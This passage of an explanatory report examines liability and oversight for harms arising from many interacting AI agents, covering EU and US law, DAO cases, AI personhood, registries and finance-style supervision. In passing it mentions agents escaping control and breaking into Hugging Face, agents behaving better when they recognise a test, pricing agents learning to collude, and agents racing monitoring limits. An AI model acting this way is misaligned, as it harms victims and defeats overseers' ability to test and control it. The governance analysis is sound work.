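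This rule could help if one of a thousand identical agents leaked a customer's medical records and nobody could tell which. It is less useful if the agents differ, and many courts have refused to extend it to other products because they weren't identical. It also doesn't fit the store-credit rule, because every shop's terms are known and together they produce that rule.

A no-fault fund can compensate people without identifying a culprit. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In return, the law protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the parents of a girl who had seizures after a vaccination could not sue the maker over the vaccine's design, even though they had failed to win compensation from the programme. A similar charge on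 agents' transactions could pay buyers for losses that nobody can trace, but the companies might want the same protection in return.

### Who pays when one firm is insolvent?

Suppose agents from three firms exchange files and together destroy a family's photo archive, causing a loss of 100. A court finds firm A 50% responsible, firm B 30% and firm C 20%, but firm A has no money.

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all 100 from firm B, which can then ask firm C to contribute. Legal systems differ on who bears an insolvent firm's share. The table assumes that B and C split it in proportion to their own shares:

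| | Share of responsibility | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (insolvent) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Firm C | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Family receives | | 50 | 100 |

If firm A is insolvent, the family loses whatever A can't pay under the first rule, while the other two firms pay it under the second. Market-share liability in California works like the first rule, so victims lose whatever the missing or bankrupt makers would have owed.

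Joint and several liability gives B a reason to check that A has insurance before letting its agent deal with A's. It can also be harsh. If a thousand firms' agents contributed to a harm and only one firm had money, that firm could owe all the damages for a tiny contribution. Many American states have limited the rule because of cases like this.

### Software that was said to have no owner

Some cryptocurrency projects were designed so that no one would be in charge, and American courts have had to decide whether anyone is legally responsible for them. Many of these projects are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which holders of digital tokens vote on how to run shared software.

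The Ooki DAO ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company that built the platform handed control to the DAO in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading, one of the founders had said that the founders would be unable to comply with regulators' demands because they had given everything to the community. The Commission sued the DAO, and a federal judge in California let it deliver the lawsuit through the platform's help chat and online forum. In June 2023, the judge ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break the law. He fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the ruling didn't test the strongest opposing arguments.

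In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued Lido, a DAO whose software pools people's cryptocurrency to earn returns, after losing money on its tokens. He also sued several investment firms that held the tokens. In November 2024, another federal judge in California let most of the case go ahead, including the claims against three large investors that Samuels said had helped run Lido, but dismissed a fourth investor. The judge found that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership, which people can form unintentionally by carrying on a business together for profit. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so participants in a DAO meant to have no owner could each owe more than a shareholder would. But this was an early ruling that assumed Samuels's account of the facts was true.

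The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled on software that nobody could control. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency deposits to hide who sent what. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Some of its programs were immutable, meaning that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the court held that these programs were not "property" under the sanctions law, because nobody could own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

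Even then, the law could reach people who had worked on the software. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it could not agree on two other charges. The conviction did not give anyone a way to switch off the immutable programs.

None of these cases closely resembles the market of shopping agents. Lido's members allegedly shared a business, whereas the shops compete and have no common funds or votes. A court that called the shops a partnership would be inventing a joint enterprise, just as calling the market a group agent would invent a common goal. The immutable programs come closer, because their developers had permanently given up control. But although no single shop can change the refund rule, each can still change its own terms.

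### RealPage and shared pricing software

Competitors can also act through a company that supplies all of them. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data about their leases and that its software used the data to help them avoid competing on price. Tenants had already filed their own suits, and by October 2025 more than two dozen landlords and managers had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle them.

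In November 2025, the Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage that required no payment but would change how its software sets rents in future. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and change features that discouraged price cuts. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. The tenants' separate settlements compensate people for rents they have already paid.

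Companies do not break American antitrust law just by using the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued did not claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software, or that it had shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

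RealPage was a convenient defendant because one company collected the data and wrote the software. If each landlord had instead used a separate agent that learned to keep rents high, as the agents in the pricing experiments learned to keep prices high, the government would have had no central company to sue and probably no agreement to prove.

### What European law will cover

From 9 December 2026, the EU treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was at fault. The final text that the Council of the European Union published before signature deals with several of the problems that arise when agents interact:

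| Problem | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The agent learned the harmful behaviour after its sale | Courts must consider its ability to learn, and a maker whose design lets it develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable |
| The harm came from contact with other products | Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of products that people can be expected to use together |
| One company made the agent and another the model | Both can be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
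| Several companies are liable | The victim can claim the whole loss from any of them |
| Nobody can find an EU company responsible for the product | A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
| The victim can't explain how the AI works | A court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if proof would be excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right |
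| A contract disclaims liability | The disclaimer has no effect against the injured person |

The one-month rule is useful when a power holder hasn't been traced, because it gives sellers a strong reason to keep records. The ban on disclaimers matters because AI suppliers use them so often.

But the directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not money lost on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. The family in the example could claim for its photos, but a buyer who gets store credit instead of cash could not use the directive. Neither could Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim. A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the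 directive may not cover agents that escape from a test. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. But an older product can count as new if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it, so some older agents may come under the directive later.

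Member states also have to write the directive into national law. The German parliament was due to vote on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the bill had passed. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Victims there may have to rely on the old law for a while, because a directive generally can't by itself impose duties on private companies.

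The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue over a company's carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wanted the new act to cover testing and development, which would address part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

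The AI Act mostly imposes duties on companies, which can be fined for breaking them, but it does not set up a general system for compensating victims. Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components to get the information and technical help it needs.

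These duties will start later than the EU first planned because of an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Ordinary shopping agents probably don't count as high-risk. The duties of companies that make general-purpose models already apply, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

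### "The AI did it" in American courts

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a company or person sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect the following January as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The law stops defendants from arguing that their AI agent acted on its own, but it doesn't create a new ground for suing. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. A shopkeeper could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen how her agent would react to ten thousand other agents, which may be her best argument when the harm arises from their interaction.

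The federal government has no comparable law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that escape their owners' control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. But Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of agents' everyday mistakes, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control.

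### Sorting agents like dogs

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have tried to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their "canine" framework, which draws on medieval English law about animals. It asks how dangerous an AI system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it:

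| | Someone can answer for it | No one can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners are liable for both Pomeranians and pit bulls, but the law regulates pit bulls more closely. Medieval people mostly put up with foxes but tried to eliminate wolves.

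Farrar offers OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were dangerous, but they had an owner, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. An owner who loses control of an animal still owns it, and a company might welcome the wolf category because it would suggest that the company no longer owned its agents.

The framework also classifies systems one at a time. Each shopping agent counts as a harmless dog with a known owner, but the store-credit rule can't be attributed to any one agent. Medieval law is less helpful here because it has no category for the combined effects of many well-behaved animals.

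### Looking through the agent to the people behind it

*Operational Agency* proposes a way to find human fault behind an agent's conduct. In its example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for the copying, the developer sold a tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents.

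A court would examine three features of the AI system as evidence about the people who built and used it. It would treat the system's objectives as a proxy for their intent, what the system could predict as a proxy for their foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they had taken. The court would then divide responsibility using a graph of how the users, companies and agents had influenced one another. For example, if the system had predicted that its agents would copy protected work, and its developer had given it no way to stop, the developer would have trouble arguing that the copying was an accident.

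This method seems most useful when a few companies built and deployed the agents. The features are also only indirect evidence of what a developer wanted, because an agent may have picked up its goal from other agents. In the shopping market, the graph would include thousands of owners whose agents each pursued an ordinary profit with ordinary safeguards, so the method would correctly find no one at fault.

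Criminal law has more trouble assigning liability, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people online to do physical tasks. Each worker might do something that looks innocent, such as delivering a parcel, without knowing it is part of a crime. He proposes making users and workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, and giving developers duties to prevent harm to the public. He also considers holding the AI itself responsible, but finds this unsatisfying in practice.

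### Should an AI be a legal person?

Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so a legislature could make AI systems legal persons too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Similarly, a law could let people sue an AI system without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has feelings. The system would need what the paper calls an address, such as an entry in a register, so that courts could find it.

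Legal personhood would help most when an agent's owner has died or disappeared. When an agent has an owner, personhood could make things worse for victims. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

Owners can already limit their personal liability by dividing a business among several companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough to make him personally liable. An owner of AI agents could go much further by creating a separate legal person for every agent and moving its profits out each evening, so that anyone the agent harmed could sue only a legal person with no money.

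Argentina's plan for AI-run companies raises the same concern. Victims could sue such a company, but doing so would be worthwhile only if it had money. The most important details are therefore how much capital or insurance the company must keep, and whether any person must pay what it can't. American law may already allow something similar. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, use its operating agreement to put software in charge, and then withdraw. Idaho and Utah have meanwhile passed laws that deny personhood to AI.

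If every shopping agent became a legal person with enough insurance, buyers would have ten thousand more potential defendants. But buyers would still have no ground for suing most of them, because offering store credit is generally lawful if the buyer agreed to it.

### Paying for harm and controlling its cause

A compensation fund could repay every buyer who wanted cash, but the agents would still insist on store credit. If shops paid a flat charge into the fund on every sale, they would have no reason to change their terms. Charging them only on sales whose terms exclude cash refunds would give them a reason to offer such refunds.

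Liability can work in the same way, as a charge on the ten firms whose agents slow down their suppliers. Each agent earns its owner 4 and costs every firm 1. If owners had to pay the other nine firms for that harm, running an agent would cost its owner 10 in total, and each firm would switch its agent off whatever the others did, without gaining any control over the other nine agents.

But this works only if the law requires compensation for the harm, and courts usually don't award damages to firms that lose business because a supplier is busy. Somebody must also be able to measure each agent's contribution and find it worthwhile to sue. Buyers who each lose a few dollars rarely sue unless they can bring a case together.

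Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds the defendant's wealth. A company with $10 million risks the same amount whether its agents do $10 million or $10 billion in damage. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues for changing the law to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for their systems' conduct. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals the risk of one too large to compensate. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money and time to reduce it.

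## Which institutions could oversee the whole ecosystem?

Courts and compensation funds deal with harm one claim at a time. To change refund terms across the whole shopping market, an institution would need information about all the agents and authority over the conditions they share. No institution has both at present. Researchers and governments have proposed several that might fill part of the gap, often by borrowing from finance, transport or the management of shared resources:

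| Institution | What it could see | What it could change | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Who owns each agent | Which agents may trade | The agency that keeps the register |
| Operator of an agent market | Every deal in that market | The market's rules, fees and pauses | The market's owner |
| Regulator enforcing risk assessments | Each large platform's account of its own risks | The design of those platforms | The regulator's head |
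| Supervisor with financial tools | How far firms depend on the same suppliers | Limits on that dependence, and trading halts | The supervisor's head |
| Accident investigator | Every firm's records of one accident | Nothing directly, since it can only recommend | Its board |
| Several overlapping authorities | Most of the market, if they share data | A different part of the market each | Each authority for its own part |

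### Knowing whose agent it is

A register of AI agents would link each agent to a person or company through an identifier that nobody else could forge, much as number plates link cars to their owners. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to register before entering a market. The requirement would also cover agents created by other agents, so that a chain of ten agents would still lead back to an owner. They also suggest keeping records in a ledger where each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry would leave codes that no longer match.

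In November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's parliament, proposed a registry where people could check an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the government supports the aim but will build on industry standards before deciding whether it needs a national registry. Singapore's central bank is developing a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a payment goes through. The government is also building an internal registry that names the officer responsible for each of its own agents. The minister Jasmin Lau told parliament, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." In the United States, the standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that includes work on how to identify them.

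American stock market regulators have tried something similar. They needed almost five months to publish their full account of the Flash Crash, partly because no single database held all the orders. In 2012 they required the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which took most of a decade. Critics said a government database of everyone's trades threatened privacy, and in 2025 the regulator let brokers leave out customers' names, addresses and birth years. A record of what people's agents do could reveal much more, because agents may buy medicines or book appointments with a divorce lawyer.

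People with something to hide could also choose not to register. The matplotlib agent's operator would presumably have stayed anonymous unless GitHub had blocked unregistered agents. So a registry needs help from the platforms and payment companies that agents depend on.

### Rules for the place where agents meet

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten come home with a catch, so fewer captains will turn back on the next trip. Developers can likewise train AI agents to behave well, but if the environment keeps rewarding agents that don't, good behaviour becomes a disadvantage. Bariach and Law therefore want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in training each model.

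The boats are only an analogy, but Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread once the system had accepted it, give it some support.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls a market of agents a "sandbox economy" and sorts such markets by whether someone designed them and how easily their effects spread into the human economy. The researchers expect that, without intervention, a large agent economy will arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They suggest giving each person's agent the same starting budget in a virtual currency, so that rich users can't outbid everyone else for scarce things. This wouldn't have helped the people in Project Deal who had the weaker agent, because their disadvantage came from the agent's skill.

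*Distributional AGI Safety*, by some of the same researchers, proposes four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. If the layers fail for different reasons, none has to be perfect. Several of the market rules charge for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database that repeats 95% of what is already there, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches worse. A market operator would also have the authority to charge for running an agent that slows everyone down, which none of the ten firms had.

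Other rules would discourage carelessness or slow activity down. An agent might have to put down a deposit before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted carelessly. If activity rose suspiciously fast, the operator could first make transactions more expensive, then limit how often agents may act, and finally pause all nonessential activity. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent may not stop its work, because it may have delegated parts of it to other agents. The market would therefore need a way to track delegated work.

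The researchers acknowledge that a sealed market would be safe but nearly useless, since people want agents to buy real things. Every connection to the outside world is a way for harm to get out, which they call the leakage problem. People could check important actions before they take effect, but not millions of them. The researchers add that safer agents may cost more to run and lose business to less safe ones. They suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more, though buyers would have to care about the certificates.

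No one has tested this whole package on a large market. Whoever ran such a market would also have enormous influence over it, including the power to set the refund terms. If the operator were a private company, shops that disliked its rules could move to a competitor with looser ones.

### Making platforms examine themselves

The EU already requires some companies to look for harms they did not intend. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include risks to elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, such as changing their algorithms. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the European Commission can fine a company up to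 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Enforcement has been slow. The duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, none of which fall under Articles 34 and 35. In July 2025 it had reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu assessed its risks using general information about the industry instead of studying its own marketplace. Test shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products there, including baby toys. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling.

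The Temu case suggests that a regulator can catch a careless assessment when it can check the result independently. The store-credit rule would be harder to catch. A marketplace could truthfully report that it does not set refund terms, and the shops are too small to have to report anything. The AI Act imposes a comparable duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but each developer assesses the risks of its own model, not those of a market where that model interacts with others. A regulator could ask every large company the same question about refund terms and combine the answers, but it would have to suspect the problem first.

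### Voluntary rules in Washington and Singapore

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check that they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

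Under the accord between the White House and major AI developers, controls should monitor what models can do and keep them from breaking into computer systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

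Under the voluntary accord on AI standards, each company agreed to steps for policing itself, although Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An auditor at OpenAI might notice hundreds of its agents attacking another company, which would be valuable, but couldn't see what happens when OpenAI's agents bargain with Google's. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign the accord.

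Singapore gives companies more practical advice. The government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies do not have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Under the framework, companies should limit what agents can do before using them, decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agents, and train the people who use them.

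The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives the example of Dayos, a software company that sorts its IT requests by risk. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, by itself. It needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%, and it may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

This version also covers risks from groups of agents. It warns that pricing agents at different organisations might converge on higher prices without being told to, and that a support agent offering refunds could clash with another agent that blocks them. A shop's manager can resolve the refund clash because both agents belong to the shop, but no manager can decide the terms of the whole market. The framework acknowledges that outcomes are harder to test for when agents cross organisational boundaries. In October 2026 the government said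 it was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Tools from finance

Bank supervisors have long worried about harm that no single bank intends. If every bank sells the same assets to protect itself, prices collapse and all the banks suffer. Four tools that financial regulators use might apply to AI agents.

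In a stress test, the supervisor asks every large bank what it would lose in the same imaginary recession. American regulators did this with 19 banks in 2009 and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Publishing the results is widely thought to have calmed investors. A supervisor of AI agents could put the most popular models into a simulated shopping market, introduce a faulty update to one of them, and count how many honest refund claims fail. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms in October 2026, so qualified testers may become easier to find. But bank supervisors can draw on many real recessions and measure losses in money. Nobody has a comparable history of agent markets, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

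Limits on concentration stop one failure from bringing down everything else. International rules generally prevent a large bank from lending any one borrower more than a quarter of the bank's core capital. A similar rule could stop any one model from running more than a quarter of the shops' agents, so a bad update to one model would reach at most a quarter of the shops. The limit would help less if the other models had the same flaw. It would also mean that one developer could no longer fix every agent at once.

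Supervisors can also watch a shared supplier directly. In November 2025, EU financial authorities named 19 technology companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system and placed them under joint oversight. The overseers can inspect these companies and make recommendations. They are responsible only for risks to finance, so they would have no reason to look at refund terms.

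Trading halts have the longest record, and China's experience shows most clearly how they can backfire. American exchanges halted the whole stock market four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in good order each time. China introduced a halt on 4 January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes if shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the system the next day. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt stopped them from selling. Agents that learned where a limit was might rush to act in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents for reasons like this, but a secret limit is harder for the public to question. Halts are also better suited to sudden spirals than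 to stable states like the store-credit rule, which a pause would not change.

### An investigator with no power to punish

An accident investigator can collect evidence from more than one company, at least about a single event. The NTSB, which investigated the crash in Tempe, can demand evidence from manufacturers, operators and governments. It has been independent of the US Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the officials who write the safety rules. An equivalent for AI could have required both OpenAI and Hugging Face to hand over records after the break-in.

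An investigator that can only make recommendations may know how to prevent a type of accident for decades while such accidents continue. The NTSB, which cannot order anyone to follow its advice, began recommending systems that automatically stop trains about to crash after two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969. Congress did not require these systems until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

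Its independence also has to survive a change of government. In 2022 the United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, to study major computer break-ins. In 2024 the board blamed an intrusion at Microsoft on a series of avoidable errors by the company. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hackers' access to American phone networks. Congress had not established the board by law, so its members were easy to dismiss.

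Accidents among agents may also cross borders. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel could help each side warn the other, but exchanging messages is much less than investigating an incident together.

### Many overseers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who managed a shared resource without a single ruler or private ownership. She called arrangements with many centres of authority polycentric. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) closely resembles the ten firms. By the 1940s, companies and towns near Los Angeles were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and seawater was seeping in. Anyone who cut back alone would have left more water for the others to pump.

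The pumpers solved the problem through several institutions, with no one running the whole system. They formed an association. A court case established how much each was taking, and most agreed to cut back on condition that enough of the others did. A state official measured everyone's pumping and published the figures, so each pumper could see that the others were keeping to the agreement. A new public district charged for pumping to pay for refilling the basin.

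Ostrom found that such arrangements last longer when people know who belongs to the group, can monitor one another with little effort and have an easy way to settle disputes. Wells stay in place and their owners meet again every year, but agents can appear under new names and move between platforms in seconds. An agent market would therefore first need registries and shared records to give it some of the stability that the water users had from the start.

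In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli also rejects a single ruler, disagreeing with Hobbes that only a sovereign could end disorder. By default, he expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He considers this worse than the arrangements Ostrom's water users developed. He prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as he finds in markets. He would judge any such system by whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach an authority able to put it right.

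*The Digital Gorilla* applies a similar idea to society as a whole. It treats AI as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and companies, and proposes checks and balances to keep any of the four from dominating the rest. This works better for an AI system that a regulator can identify and restrain than for a market of agents with no common will to restrain. Governments seem to accept, at least in writing, that several authorities are needed. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

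Overlapping authorities can also leave a dangerous gap between them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many regulators watched parts of the American insurer AIG, but only the Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the whole group, including a unit that insured mortgage investments. The office was an agency for savings banks, and it oversaw AIG because the company owned a small one. It did not grasp the danger in the unit, and the government had to commit over $180 billion to rescue the company. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010.

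### One address for complaints

With a single overseer, AIG's regulators would have had no such excuse. A buyer who wanted cash refunds would know where to complain, and one body could compare reports from every marketplace. But whoever controlled that body would also control much else, and a government could use it for its own purposes. Staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the centre were the only institution able to restrain AI companies, no other institution could make up for its loss of independence.

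The EU's data protection law offers a compromise. People can complain to the authority in their own country, even if the company is based elsewhere. One lead authority, usually where the company has its European headquarters, investigates and drafts a decision. The other authorities can object, and a board of all the authorities settles disputes. In December 2020 Ireland's authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people how it used their data. Other countries objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and in 2021 Ireland raised the fine to €225 million. This way of sharing power is slow, since the case took almost three years, but it let the other authorities overrule a timid lead authority.

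For the shopping agents, a consumer authority could take the lead and would have to answer every complaint by a deadline, even when someone else had to provide the remedy. Other bodies could demand data from marketplaces or change their rules, and a court could review what these bodies did. The lead authority would have a duty like that of the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, but less power, since it could not rewrite the others' decisions. Some disputes over blame would remain because there would be no dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense.

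If these bodies could together end the store-credit rule, they would hold the power over it. They might decide to keep it, perhaps because most buyers preferred lower prices to cash refunds. The buyer who needs her money for the rent would still not have it, but she could demand their reasons and challenge the decision in court.
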